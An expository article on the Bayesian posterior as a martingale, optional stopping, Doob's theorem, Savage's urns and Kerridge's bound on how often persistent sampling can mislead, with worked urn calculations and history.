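# The Bayesian posterior as a martingale, and what this implies for stopping early

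## Why the posterior is a martingale

In Bayesian statistics, the prior is the probability an observer gives a hypothesis before seeing the data, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. An observer who updates after every observation has a sequence of posteriors. This sequence is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything seen so far, equals its present value. If she now gives the hypothesis a probability of 75 percent, the next observation may move her to 90 or 50 percent, but the average of the possible new values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, is 75 percent.

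The martingale property matters for optional stopping, the practice of deciding whether to keep collecting data by looking at the data so far. Researchers end an experiment early because the result already looks convincing, or continue because it doesn't yet. With many standard tests, this can push the Type I error rate, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, well above the reported rate. A common Bayesian reply is that a posterior means the same thing whatever led the experimenter to stop. The martingale property and a closely related one support this reply, but the extent to which it holds depends on which probabilities one averages over.

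### Two urns and Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose one urn holds three red balls and one black, and another holds three black and one red. A fair coin flip decides which urn to use. An experimenter who has not seen the result draws balls from that urn one at a time, replacing each before the next draw. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that the urn holds three red balls and one black, and $H_0$ the hypothesis that it holds three black and one red. Both are simple hypotheses because each fixes one distribution for the data. On its own, "the urn holds more red than black" would be a composite hypothesis because it allows several distributions.

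The draws have distribution $P_1$ under $H_1$ and $P_0$ under $H_0$. The distribution for the whole procedure, including the coin toss, is $P$, the mixture of $P_1$ and $P_0$ weighted by the prior. It describes what the experimenter expects to see. The prior probability of $H_1$ is $\pi_0 = 1/2$, and its posterior probability after $t$ draws is $\pi_t$.

Bayes' rule gives $H_1$ the posterior $\pi_0 P_1(\text{data})/P(\text{data})$ and $H_0$ the posterior $(1-\pi_0)P_0(\text{data})/P(\text{data})$. Dividing the first by the second removes $P(\text{data})$ and leaves the odds form of the rule:

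$$\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t} \;=\; \frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}\times L_t, \qquad L_t=\frac{P_1(\text{data})}{P_0(\text{data})}.$$

The quantity $L_t$ is the likelihood ratio. A red ball has probability 3/4 under $H_1$ and 1/4 under $H_0$, so each red ball multiplies the odds by 3, and each black ball divides them by 3. The likelihood ratio therefore depends only on the lead $d$ of red over black, and equals $3^d$. The posterior is 1/2 at $d=0$, 3/4 at $d=1$, 9/10 at $d=2$ and 27/28 at $d=3$. When black leads by 1, 2 or 3, the posterior is 1/4, 1/10 or 1/28.

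Solving the odds form for the posterior gives

$$\pi_t=\frac{\pi_0 L_t}{\pi_0 L_t+1-\pi_0}.$$

QuantEcon's *Likelihood Ratio Processes and Bayesian Learning*, a lecture from an online economics course, derives the same formula by applying one update after another. Updating on a hundred observations one at a time therefore gives the same posterior as updating on all of them at once.

### Records, martingales and stopping times

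The following definitions make the claim about averages exact. A filtration is the record of what the experimenter knows at each time, with nothing forgotten. Let $\mathcal F_t$ be the record after $t$ draws, which here is the colours of the first $t$ balls in order. For any uncertain quantity $X$, the conditional expectation $E[X\mid\mathcal F_t]$ is the average of $X$ over the possibilities consistent with the record. We write $E$ for an average under $P$, and $E_1$ and $E_0$ for averages under $P_1$ and $P_0$.

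A sequence $X_0, X_1, X_2,\dots$ is a martingale if each $X_t$ is known from the record at time $t$, has a finite mean absolute value, and satisfies

$$E[X_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=X_t .$$

The standard example of a martingale is a gambler's winnings when she stakes one unit on each toss of a fair coin. If she is 10 ahead now, she will be 11 or 9 ahead after the next toss, with equal chances, so her expected winnings are still 10. A sequence can have a constant mean over time without being a martingale. Sheffield's lecture slides, *Martingales and the optional stopping theorem*, give the example of the sequence $-A, A, -A, A, \ldots$, where a single coin toss sets $A$ to $+1$ or $-1$. Every term has mean zero, but anyone who has seen one term knows that the next is its negative, so the sequence is not a martingale.

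A stopping time $\tau$ is a time to stop that the experimenter can recognise when it comes, using only the data observed so far. "Stop at the third red ball" and "stop when the posterior first reaches 9/10" both define stopping times. "Stop at the last red ball among the first hundred draws" does not, because an experimenter who draws a red ball at draw 60 cannot know whether another will follow by draw 100. The moment when the posterior is highest is not a stopping time either, because later draws may raise the posterior further.

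### Two proofs

The shorter proof starts from a variable that equals 1 if $H_1$ is true and 0 if it is false. Call it $\mathbf 1_{H_1}$. Its average is the probability of $H_1$, so the posterior is a conditional expectation: $\pi_t=E[\mathbf 1_{H_1}\mid\mathcal F_t]$. The law of iterated expectations is the rule that averaging a better-informed average over the extra information gives back the less-informed average. Applied here,

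$$E[\pi_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=E\big[\,E[\mathbf 1_{H_1}\mid\mathcal F_{t+1}]\;\big|\;\mathcal F_t\big]=E[\mathbf 1_{H_1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=\pi_t .$$

Successive best estimates of any fixed quantity with a finite mean behave in the same way, so the result does not require urns, independent draws, or only two hypotheses. Probabilists call such a sequence of estimates a Doob martingale. Sheffield's example is the amount of oil under a piece of land, re-estimated after each of ten geological tests.

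The proof uses the condition that the record keeps all earlier draws. Suppose the experimenter has drawn one red ball, but from now on remembers only the latest ball. Her posterior is 3/4, and after the next draw it will be 3/4 if the ball is red and 1/4 if it is not. The next ball is red with probability 5/8, as the calculation below shows, so the average of her next posterior is $\tfrac58\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac{9}{16}$, well below her current 3/4.

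The other proof works out a single update, and it is the one QuantEcon uses. Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ be the probabilities of the next observation $x$ under the two hypotheses. An experimenter whose posterior is $\pi_t$ expects $x$ with probability

$$m(x)=\pi_t\,p_1(x)+(1-\pi_t)\,p_0(x),$$

and if $x$ comes, her new posterior is $\pi_t\,p_1(x)/m(x)$. The average of the new posterior is therefore

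$$E[\pi_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=\sum_x \frac{\pi_t\,p_1(x)}{m(x)}\;m(x)=\pi_t\sum_x p_1(x)=\pi_t .$$

The predictive probability $m(x)$ cancels because it is both the denominator in Bayes' rule and the weight in the average. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum.

We can check this by hand with the urns. After one red ball the posterior is 3/4. The next ball is red with probability $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac58$, which would take the posterior to 9/10, and black with probability 3/8, which would take it back to 1/2. The average posterior after the next draw is $\tfrac58\cdot\tfrac9{10}+\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac9{16}+\tfrac3{16}=\tfrac34$.

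### Under whose probabilities the property holds

The weights 5/8 and 3/8 in that check come from the experimenter's own measure $P$, which mixes the two urns in the proportions she currently believes. The urn on the table yields red with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, not 5/8. Sheffield, in *Martingales and risk neutral probability*, notes that probabilities computed from a person's own measure form a martingale with respect to that measure, and that this implies nothing about how well informed the measure is. QuantEcon goes a little further and suggests reading Bayes' law less as a theory of learning than as an account of how new information affects someone who thinks she already knows the joint distribution of everything.

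Someone who knew which urn was on the table would expect the experimenter's posterior to drift. After she draws one red ball, her posterior that the urn is mostly red is 3/4. If the urn is mostly red, her next posterior will average $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac9{10}+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12=0.8$. If it is mostly black, the average will be $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac9{10}+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12=0.6$. She doesn't know which urn she has, so she weights these averages by 3/4 and 1/4 and expects a next posterior of $\tfrac34\cdot0.8+\tfrac14\cdot0.6=0.75$, the same as her current one.

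The drift is general, and the proof goes through the likelihood ratio. Assume that any observation possible under one hypothesis is possible under the other. Under $P_0$ the likelihood ratio is itself a martingale, because

$$E_0[L_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=L_t\sum_x p_0(x)\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}=L_t\sum_x p_1(x)=L_t .$$

If the mostly black urn is on the table, the next draw multiplies $L_t$ by 3 with probability 1/4 and by 1/3 with probability 3/4, so the expected multiplier is 1. The same calculation with the hypotheses swapped shows that $1/L_t$ is a martingale under $P_1$.

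Jensen's inequality does the rest. For a function whose graph bends downward (a concave function), the average of the function's values is at most its value at the average; for a graph that bends upward (a convex function) the inequality turns round. As a function of $L_t$, the posterior $\pi_0L_t/(\pi_0L_t+1-\pi_0)$ is concave, so

$$E_0[\pi_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]\le\pi_t .$$

As a function of $1/L_t$, the posterior is $\pi_0/(\pi_0+(1-\pi_0)/L_t)$, which is convex, so

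$$E_1[\pi_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]\ge\pi_t .$$

A process that tends upward in this sense is a submartingale, and one that tends downward is a supermartingale. Both inequalities are strict whenever the next observation could change the posterior.

The size of the drift depends only on $\pi_t$ and the variance $V$ of the next posterior under $P$, given the record. Passing from $P$ to $P_1$ multiplies the weight of each next observation by $p_1(x)/m(x)$, which equals $\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t$. Hence $E_1[\pi_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=E[\pi_{t+1}^2\mid\mathcal F_t]/\pi_t=\pi_t+V/\pi_t$, and the same argument under $P_0$ gives $E_0[\pi_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=\pi_t-V/(1-\pi_t)$. In the urn example $V$ is 0.0375, so the drift is $+0.05$ if the urn is mostly red and $-0.15$ if it is mostly black, as found above.

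When a single observation carries little information, the upward drift is tiny, and chance easily hides it. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, imagine a die that is fair with probability 0.9 and loaded with probability 0.1. The loaded die shows a five with probability 1/5 and every other face with probability 4/25. If the die is loaded, four throws in five show some other face and lower the posterior for "loaded" to about 0.096, while one in five raises it to about 0.118. The average is 0.10064, barely above the prior of 0.1. So a single throw will probably move the posterior the wrong way, even though Francetich and Kreps prove that, for any state of nature, the expected posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below its prior.

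Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, strengthen this result from averages to whole distributions. They show that, for every threshold, the posterior of a state is at least as likely to exceed it when that state is true as under the mixture. This follows from the reweighting used above, because moving from $P$ to $P_1$ gives extra weight to exactly those records on which the posterior of $H_1$ is high.

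The downward half of the result holds in general only for two hypotheses. With three or more, the posterior of a false hypothesis can rise in expectation, and according to *Posterior Probabilities: Nonmonotonicity, Log-Concavity, and Turán's Inequality* it may go up and down many times. Suppose we add a third urn with four red balls, give each urn a prior of 1/3, and draw from the all-red urn, so that every draw is red. The posterior of the false hypothesis "three red, one black" rises from 1/3 to 3/8, then falls to 9/26, then 27/92, and on towards zero. It rises at first because the early red balls count mainly against the mostly black urn.

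Under $P_0$, $L_t$ is a test martingale, meaning a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1. It does not grow on average if the null hypothesis $H_0$ is true, so a large value is evidence against $H_0$. At any fixed number of draws, $L_t$ is also an e-value, which Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define as a nonnegative statistic with a mean of at most one under the null hypothesis. Guarantees from $L_t$ hold under $P_0$ alone and need no prior, while those from $\pi_t$ hold under $P$.

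### The posterior at a stopping time

A martingale has the same mean at every fixed time. Doob's optional stopping theorem extends this to times that depend on the data. In the form Sheffield gives, if $X_t$ is a martingale that stays within fixed bounds and $\tau$ is a stopping time, then $E[X_\tau]=X_0$.

To prove that $E[\pi_\tau]=\pi_0$, consider a process that follows $\pi_t$ until $\tau$ and then stays fixed at $\pi_\tau$. The record at time $t$ determines whether this process has already frozen, and its expected next change is zero in either case, so its mean after $n$ steps is still $\pi_0$. The frozen process can differ from $\pi_\tau$ only on runs that have not stopped by step $n$. The difference is at most 1, and the probability of such runs tends to zero as $n$ grows, so $E[\pi_\tau]=\pi_0$. If the experimenter might never stop, the result still holds, provided $\pi_\tau$ is defined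 as the limit of $\pi_t$ on the endless runs.

The bound matters in the last step. If the gambler with the fair coin quits as soon as she is one unit ahead, she will get there with probability one. Her winnings when she quits therefore average 1, although she started from 0 and every bet was fair. ProofWiki's *Doob's Optional Stopping Theorem* lists three conditions, any one of which is enough to rule this out: the stopping time has a fixed upper limit; it is finite with probability one and a single variable with a finite mean bounds the whole process; or it has a finite mean and the steps of the process have a fixed maximum size. The gambler fails all three, because she has no deadline, her losses before she quits have no limit, and the mean time until she is ahead is infinite. A posterior lies between 0 and 1, so it always has the bound that the second condition requires.

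This theorem still concerns only an average over all the ways in which an experiment might end. An experimenter who has stopped at 9/10 wants to know about the ending she got. The fact she needs is stronger:

$$P(H_1\mid\mathcal F_\tau)=\pi_\tau ,$$

where $\mathcal F_\tau$ is the record up to the moment of stopping. The posterior computed as if the number of draws had been fixed in advance is still the probability of $H_1$ given everything she knows when she stops, including the fact that she stopped.

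To prove it, take any event $A$ that she can check from the record at the moment of stopping, and split it by the time at which she stops. The event "$A$ happened and she stopped at draw $t$" belongs to the record at $t$. By the definition of $\pi_t$ as a conditional probability, the chance that this event happens and $H_1$ is true equals the average of $\pi_t$ over the event. Adding up over all $t$,

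$$P(H_1\cap A)=\sum_t E\big[\pi_t\,\mathbf 1_{A\,\cap\,\{\tau=t\}}\big]=E[\pi_\tau\,\mathbf 1_A].$$

Since this holds for every such $A$, $\pi_\tau$ is the conditional probability of $H_1$ given $\mathcal F_\tau$. If the stopping rule depends only on the balls drawn, then given a particular record, she would stop there under either hypothesis. Stopping therefore contributes the same factor to the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and the factor cancels.

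One consequence is that the posterior is calibrated when she stops, meaning that among all the times she stops with a posterior of $q$, $H_1$ is true in a fraction $q$ of them. Suppose, for example, that she stops as soon as the posterior reaches 3/4, or after three balls if it hasn't. The table shows the five possible records and how often each occurs, on average, in 128 repetitions, 64 with each urn.

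| Balls drawn | Mostly red urn | Mostly black urn | Posterior of $H_1$ at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 48 | 16 | 3/4 |
| black, red, red | 9 | 3 | 3/4 |
| black, red, black | 3 | 9 | 1/4 |
| black, black, red | 3 | 9 | 1/4 |
| black, black, black | 1 | 27 | 1/28 |

She stops at 3/4 in 76 runs, and the urn is mostly red in 57 of them, which is three quarters. She stops at 1/4 in 24 runs, and the urn is mostly red in 6 of them. The average final posterior over all 128 runs is 1/2, as the optional stopping theorem requires.

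The same table also supports the opposite complaint. If she had stopped after a single ball, she would have reached 3/4 in 16 of the 64 runs with the mostly black urn. Because she continues after a disappointing start, she reaches it in 19. Her rule makes the misleading result more frequent, and calibration survives only because the rule makes the correct result more frequent in the same proportion, from 48 runs to 57. Those extra correct results come from the other urn, so they don't help an experimenter who cares about the runs with the mostly black urn taken by themselves.

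The identity requires the record to include whatever the decision to stop depends on, a condition that is easy to overlook. The experimenter can safely toss her own coin to decide when to stop, because the coin has the same chances whichever urn is on the table. But if an assistant who has looked into the urn nudges her to stop, the nudge is evidence about the urn, and a posterior computed from the balls alone omits it.

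### Where the posterior ends up

A posterior cannot go on swinging for ever, at least by the experimenter's own lights. The theorem of Lévy and Doob is that, with probability one under $P$,

$$\pi_t\longrightarrow P(H_1\mid\mathcal F_\infty),$$

where $\mathcal F_\infty$ is the whole infinite record. The limit is 0 or 1 exactly when that infinite record would settle which hypothesis is true. With the urns it would, because by the law of large numbers the share of red balls tends to 3/4 or to 1/4. The approach is fast. If the urn is mostly red, the lead of red over black grows by half a ball per draw on average, so after 20 draws the odds are typically of the order of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to one.

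Since the mean of the posterior stays at $\pi_0$, the limit must equal 1 with probability $\pi_0$ and 0 with probability $1-\pi_0$. QuantEcon checked this by simulation, using two continuous distributions instead of the urns. It drew each observation from a mixture of the two, weighted by the current posterior, which gives every sequence of observations the same probability as picking one distribution at the start according to the prior. With a prior of 0.1, the posterior had gone to 1 after 500 observations on 10.71 percent of 10,000 paths and to 0 on the rest.

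If the full record would not determine which hypothesis is true, the posterior still converges, but its limit can lie strictly between 0 and 1. An experimenter who draws one red ball and then keeps looking at it stays at 3/4. The same can happen with fresh data if the draws become less informative quickly enough. Suppose the share of red balls at draw $t$ is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon_t$ under $H_1$ and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon_t$ under $H_0$. With $\varepsilon_t=1/(4t)$ the experiment begins like the original one, but the urns become alike so fast that the posterior settles strictly between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon_t=1/(4\sqrt t)$ it goes to 0 or 1, because the sum of the squares $\varepsilon_t^2$ is infinite, whereas in the first case it is finite.

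These results date from the 1930s and 1940s. Paul Lévy worked from 1935 with sums that have the martingale property and proved the convergence theorem for the probability of an event. Jean Ville introduced the word "martingale" in his 1939 thesis (Locker 2009, *Doob at Lyon*). In 1940, Joseph Doob studied the same processes as "property E" and proved that they converge with probability one under general conditions. He adopted Ville's word in a 1948 lecture at Lyon, published in 1949, where he applied the theory to Bayesian estimation. Lévy attended the colloquium but asked Doob nothing about the lecture, and he learned only in 1950 that martingales were the processes he had been studying. According to Crépel (2009), Doob never claimed to have been first.

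The Lyon result holds for any number of hypotheses, including a continuum of parameter values. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full statement and proof. The theorem assumes that a parameter is drawn from the prior and that independent observations are then drawn from the distribution with that parameter. If different parameters always give different distributions, then, under mild technical conditions, the posterior concentrates around the true parameter with probability one. Martingale convergence shows that the posterior has a limit, as it does for two urns. The harder part of the proof is showing that a function can recover the parameter from the infinite sequence of observations and is regular enough for conditional expectations to make sense.

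Critics have pointed out that the theorem guarantees this only for a set of parameters with prior probability 1. Miller reports that a prior with all its mass on a single point meets the conditions, but the posterior then converges to the truth only if the truth is that point. In infinite-dimensional models, the set of parameters where convergence fails can be very large even under a prior that looks sensible. The web page *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* describes the result as a Bayesian being subjectively certain of converging on the truth.

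With two simple hypotheses and a prior strictly between 0 and 1, most of this worry disappears. A set with prior probability 1 must contain both hypotheses, so the posterior goes to 1 under $P_1$ and to 0 under $P_0$. The remaining worry is that neither hypothesis is true. If the urn actually holds two red and two black balls, but the experimenter still believes it is one of the original pair, then the lead of red over black is a fair-coin random walk, which returns to every value infinitely often. Her posterior will therefore rise above 0.99 and fall below 0.01 infinitely often, even though at every moment she expects it to stay where it is on average.

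## Savage's urns: sampling until the evidence reaches ten to one

When one of the two urns is actually on the table, an experimenter cannot be sure that the posterior will ever strongly favour the wrong one. The statistician Leonard Savage made this point with the same urns at a seminar of Birkbeck and Imperial Colleges in London in July 1959. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) contains his lecture and the debate that followed.

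Savage had come to argue for subjective probability, and optional stopping was one of his examples. An experimenter finds 6 red-eyed flies among 100 and stops because he thinks this is enough to overthrow a theory that puts the share at about 1 percent. Savage held that the reason for stopping does not change what 6 in 100 means. Peter Armitage asked whether, in that case, an experimenter who kept sampling could be sure of making the posterior probability of a true hypothesis as low as he liked. Armitage had in mind a normal mean, for which the answer depends on the prior. Savage answered that nobody can be sure of sampling "until the data justifies an unjustifiable conclusion", any more than anyone can build a perpetual-motion machine.

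In Savage's example, he wants to convince a listener that an urn holds mostly red balls, and she will accept a likelihood ratio of 10. He keeps drawing, with replacement, until the ratio exceeds 10. Drawing two more red balls than black gives a ratio of only 9, so he needs three more, which gives 27. If the urn holds mostly black balls, he will probably go on drawing forever. Savage gave the exact chance of this failure as 26/27 and added that general principles already imply that it is at least 9/10.

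His answer contains two claims that need separate proofs. The first is that the listener can ignore his determination when she works out her posterior, and the second is that his determination will rarely mislead her.

### Why the reason for stopping drops out

Let $s_j$ be the probability that the experimenter stops after draw $j$, given the balls drawn so far. Under Savage's rule $s_j$ is always 0 or 1, but it could lie in between if she sometimes tosses a coin to decide. Under hypothesis $H_i$, the probability that she draws $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and stops there is

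$$P_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\times(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_{n-1})\,s_n .$$

The factors involving $s$ depend only on the balls, so they cancel from the likelihood ratio. Any two stopping rules that could have ended with these balls therefore give the same posterior. This is the stopping rule principle, which *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) extends from Bayesian posteriors to statistical evidence in general. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) calls the Bayesian version $\tau$-independence.

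The same cancellation occurs with the flies. If the true share of red-eyed flies is $\lambda$, the probability of the result is proportional to $\lambda^6(1-\lambda)^{94}$, whether the experimenter planned to examine 100 flies or to stop at the sixth red-eyed one. Only the constant in front differs, so under either plan the data favour a share of 6 percent over one of 1 percent by about 357 to 1. The usual unbiased estimate of the share does depend on the plan. As Maurice Bartlett pointed out in the discussion, it is 6/100 under the first plan and 5/99 under the second.

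For the principle to apply, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) requires that the stopping rule not depend on the model's unknown parameters. Berger and Wolpert give an example in which ignoring the stopping rule would be a mistake. A coin lands heads with probability either 0.49 or 0.51. If the probability is 0.49, results arrive at an average rate of one per second, and if it is 0.51, one per hour. The experimenter stops at the first result that arrives after one minute. If she ends up with 60 results, it matters a great deal whether they took a minute or two and a half days. Recording the arrival times as data solves the problem, because the rule then depends only on the data and drops out as before.

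Savage's own rule adds no information beyond the colours of the balls drawn, even though the number of draws can be informative about the urn. If red has never led by three in 30 draws, the urn is probably mostly black. But the colours of those 30 balls already contain that information, so treating the number of draws as separate evidence would count it twice. Once red does lead by three, the likelihood ratio is 27 however many draws it took. According to Berger and Wolpert, a stopping rule is informative only if it adds something to the data, which they think is rare in practice. They do allow that an observer may change her prior if she suspects that the experimenter chose a rule because of something he knew.

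### Barnard's principle and Savage's first disbelief

Savage had not always believed this. He learned the principle from George Barnard in conversation in the summer of 1952. Barnard had proposed it in 1947, partly in a review of Abraham Wald's book *Sequential Analysis*. Savage told the London meeting that in 1952 he had thought it a scandal for a statistician to advance an idea "so patently wrong", and that he could now scarcely believe anyone resisted it. *Barnard's Birthday* (2013) complains that people like to recite this remark, but that Savage never explained what had seemed wrong to him.

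Barnard originally argued that the design of a sequential experiment is ultimately what the experimenter intended to do, which those judging the experiment cannot observe. Berger and Wolpert show what follows if intentions do count. A scientist has 100 observations from a normal distribution with unit variance, and their mean lies two standard errors from zero. If he had always planned to stop at 100, the result is significant at the 5 percent level. If he would have taken another 100 after a disappointing result, each of the two looks needs a stricter cutoff of 2.18 standard errors, and the same data are no longer significant. Suppose he takes the second 100, and the mean of all 200 lies 2.2 standard errors from zero. Suppose also that he would have taken a third batch after another disappointing result, but only if his grant were renewed. The result is then significant if the funder refuses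 the renewal, but not if the funder approves it.

The example makes the dependence on the sampling plan look absurd, but it does not show that the frequentist has miscalculated. A Type I error rate covers what a procedure would do with any data it might have seen, so the calculation has to include the plan. Berger and Wolpert accept this and instead criticize the use of error rates to measure evidence.

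The principle also seems to leave its followers open to manipulation. Suppose an unknown share $\theta$ of the balls is red, and an experimenter stops after one ball if it is red and after two otherwise. The average share of red in her sample is then $\theta+\tfrac12\theta(1-\theta)$, which is too high unless $\theta$ is 0 or 1. When half the balls are red, the average is 5/8. Berger and Wolpert reply that bias is a doubtful criterion. A more specific answer is that the posterior mean of $\theta$ is also a Doob martingale. If every $\theta$ is equally likely beforehand, the posterior mean is 2/3 after an immediate red ball, 1/2 after black then red, and 1/4 after two blacks. These outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, so the posterior mean averages 1/2, the same as the prior mean, while the sample share averages 7/12. This answer holds only on average over the prior, so it does not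 satisfy anyone who wants an unbiased estimate at each value of $\theta$.

Berger and Wolpert also argue that someone who does take the rule into account can do worse by her own standards. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the experimenter draws exactly one ball or follows the rule just described, and the first ball is red, which ends the experiment either way. If she would report a share of 1 under one design and 0.8 under the other, she could instead report 0.9 under both, which would lower her average squared error by 0.01, whatever the true share. This works for estimates because two numbers can be averaged, but it doesn't directly settle whether a test should reject a hypothesis.

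By 1959 Barnard himself had narrowed the principle. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* he says that it applies when one is choosing among fully specified hypotheses, but not when one asks whether the data fit a single hypothesis with no stated alternative. His example was a researcher who tests for extrasensory perception and vows to continue until the result is significant at one in ten thousand. Barnard would consider how long this took and regard a result that came only after a long wait as very weak evidence. Savage replied that the alternative was clear enough, since a subject with any such power should score somewhat above chance. Their disagreement is about when the theorem applies. Without an $H_1$ that gives probabilities to the data, there is no likelihood ratio and no posterior, so the cancellation above cannot occur.

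### How often persistence can succeed

The stopping rule principle doesn't limit how often a stubborn experimenter gets the result she wants. For that we need the posterior's behaviour at a stopping time. Let $p$ be the prior probability of $H_1$ and let $q$ be a higher threshold. The experimenter stops as soon as the posterior is at least $q$, and $R$ is the event that this ever happens. Calibration at the stopping time gives

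$$P(H_1\cap R)=E[\pi_\tau\,\mathbf 1_R]\ge q\,P(R).$$

The left side is at most $P(H_1)=p$. Therefore

$$P(R)\le\frac pq .$$

An experimenter can be almost sure of reaching a given posterior probability only if she starts close to it. If she starts at 10 percent, she has at most one chance in nine of ever reaching 90 percent, however long she samples and however she designs the experiment. If she starts at 50 percent, her chance of ever reaching 99 percent is at most 0.505.

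These are her own probabilities, averaged over both hypotheses. A sceptic will want to know how often she reaches $q$ when $H_1$ is false. Whenever she stops, the posterior odds of $H_0$ to $H_1$ are at most $(1-q)/q$, so

$$P(H_0\cap R)\le\frac{1-q}{q}\,P(H_1\cap R)\le\frac{1-q}{q}\,p .$$

Dividing by the prior probability of $H_0$, which is $1-p$, gives

$$P_0(R)\le\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)} .$$

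With even prior odds, a likelihood ratio of 10 corresponds to a posterior of 10/11, and the bound is 1/10. The same general principle is behind Savage's "at least 9/10". D. Kerridge published a theorem in 1963 that covers any stopping rule.

The proof of Kerridge's theorem in Gherardi (2024), *Frequentist bounds for Bayesian sequential hypothesis testing*, doesn't need martingales. Take all the records on which the experimenter stops with a likelihood ratio of at least $c$. Each of them is at least $c$ times as probable under $P_1$ as under $P_0$. Adding up over these records,

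$$P_0(\text{stop with }L\ge c)\le\frac1c\,P_1(\text{stop with }L\ge c)\le\frac1c .$$

Her reason for stopping does not appear in the sum. Gherardi adds that stopping as soon as the ratio reaches $c$ is the worst case, because no other rule can end at $c$ or above on a run where the ratio never reaches $c$. The bound therefore also covers rules that involve coin tosses, exhausted budgets or changes of plan. Later statisticians use the same inequality with test martingales to monitor experiments continuously.

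The middle expression puts a tighter limit on false alarms when a rule often misses real effects. If the experimenter reaches her threshold in only half of the runs where $H_1$ is true, she reaches it in at most $1/(2c)$ of the runs where $H_0$ is true.

Only $H_0$ has to be a simple hypothesis here. If $H_1$ allows many parameter values, the same proof works with $P_1$ replaced by an average over a prior within $H_1$, which makes $L$ a Bayes factor. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge’s law*, treats several competing hypotheses by combining all the false ones into a single mixture. If $k$ hypotheses start out equally probable, the chance that the posterior of the true one is $r$ or less when sampling stops is at most $(k-1)r/(1-r)$.

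In a 1963 paper for psychologists, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage wrote that someone who tries to push the posterior of a true hypothesis down to 0.01 will fail 99 times out of 100. At even prior odds, the chance of success is at most 1/99, so the remark is very nearly right. If the true hypothesis is one of ten that start out equally probable, the limit rises to 9/99, or one in eleven.

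### The urns worked exactly

For the urns we can compute the chance of success as well as bound it. Suppose the urn is mostly black, and let $h$ be the probability that red ever leads by one. The first ball is red with probability 1/4, which gives the lead at once. Otherwise black leads by one, and red must gain one ball to draw level and then another to go ahead. Each of these steps has probability $h$, so

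$$h=\tfrac14+\tfrac34h^2 .$$

The solutions are 1 and 1/3. A lead of one means a likelihood ratio of 3, which by Kerridge's bound has probability at most 1/3 of ever being reached, so $h=1/3$. A lead of three requires gaining one ball three times, which has probability $(1/3)^3=1/27$. Savage's rule therefore fails with probability 26/27 when the urn is mostly black, as he said. When the urn is mostly red, the lead grows by half a ball per draw on average and is certain to reach three.

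Starting from even odds, the overall chance of success is

$$\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{27}=\tfrac{14}{27}\approx0.52 .$$

She then stops at a posterior of exactly 27/28. On the other 13/27 of runs she never stops, and the posterior tends to 0. The average posterior is $\tfrac{14}{27}\cdot\tfrac{27}{28}+\tfrac{13}{27}\cdot0=\tfrac12$, the same as her prior, even though the rule stops only on success.

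The general bound $p/q$ is also 14/27 here. It is exact because she always succeeds if $H_1$ is true, and whenever she succeeds, she lands exactly on the threshold. Savage's limit of 1/10 was looser than the true 1/27 because the ratio skips 10, going from 9 to 27 in a single draw.

Endless runs are easy to overlook because an observer who sees only completed experiments will never see one. In a published set of completed experiments, every posterior would be 27/28. These posteriors would be calibrated, since 27 in every 28 of the experiments would come from the mostly red urn. But readers could not tell from the set how often experimenters had tried and failed.

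A real experimenter has to give up at some point. The table shows the same rule with a limit on the number of draws.

| Most draws allowed | Success if mostly red | Success if mostly black | Overall success | Average posterior after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.2% | 1.6% | 21.9% | 0.37 |
| 9 | 87.1% | 3.2% | 45.1% | 0.12 |
| 21 | 98.9% | 3.7% | 51.3% | 0.01 |
| no limit | 100% | 3.7% | 51.9% | 0 |

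In every row, the final posterior averages 1/2 across the successes, which end at 27/28, and the failures. Sampling longer before giving up produces more successes, but each failure then ends at a lower posterior.

Drawing more balls also adds very little to her chance of success after the first few draws. Every successful record is exactly 27 times as probable under the mostly red urn as under the mostly black one, so misleading successes arrive with the same timing as correct ones, after six draws on average. If the urn is mostly black and she is still drawing after 30 balls, black will typically lead by about 15. The bound $p/q$ applies from any point in the experiment, with her current posterior in place of $p$, so her chance of ever succeeding is then at most about one in 14 million. Wald's sequential test adds a lower limit at which she would stop and conclude that the urn is mostly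 black.

### How often a conclusion reverses

Suppose she has reached a posterior $q$ above 1/2 and wonders whether more data would bring her back to even odds. The answer follows from the same bound applied to $H_0$. Its posterior is now $1-q$ and would have to rise to 1/2, so

$$P(\text{the posterior of }H_1\text{ ever returns to }1/2\text{ or below})\le\frac{1-q}{1/2}=2(1-q).$$

Starting from a posterior probability of 0.95, the chance of such a reversal is at most 10 percent, and starting from 0.99 it is at most 2 percent. These bounds hold however much more data she collects, and of whatever kind, provided she updates correctly and her model is right.

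The urns attain this bound as well. From 27/28 it is 1/14. To return to even odds, red must lose its lead of three. If the urn is mostly red, that has probability 1/27, by the calculation above with the colours exchanged. If the urn is mostly black, it is certain. Weighting by her current posterior gives

$$\tfrac{27}{28}\cdot\tfrac1{27}+\tfrac1{28}\cdot1=\tfrac1{28}+\tfrac1{28}=\tfrac1{14}.$$
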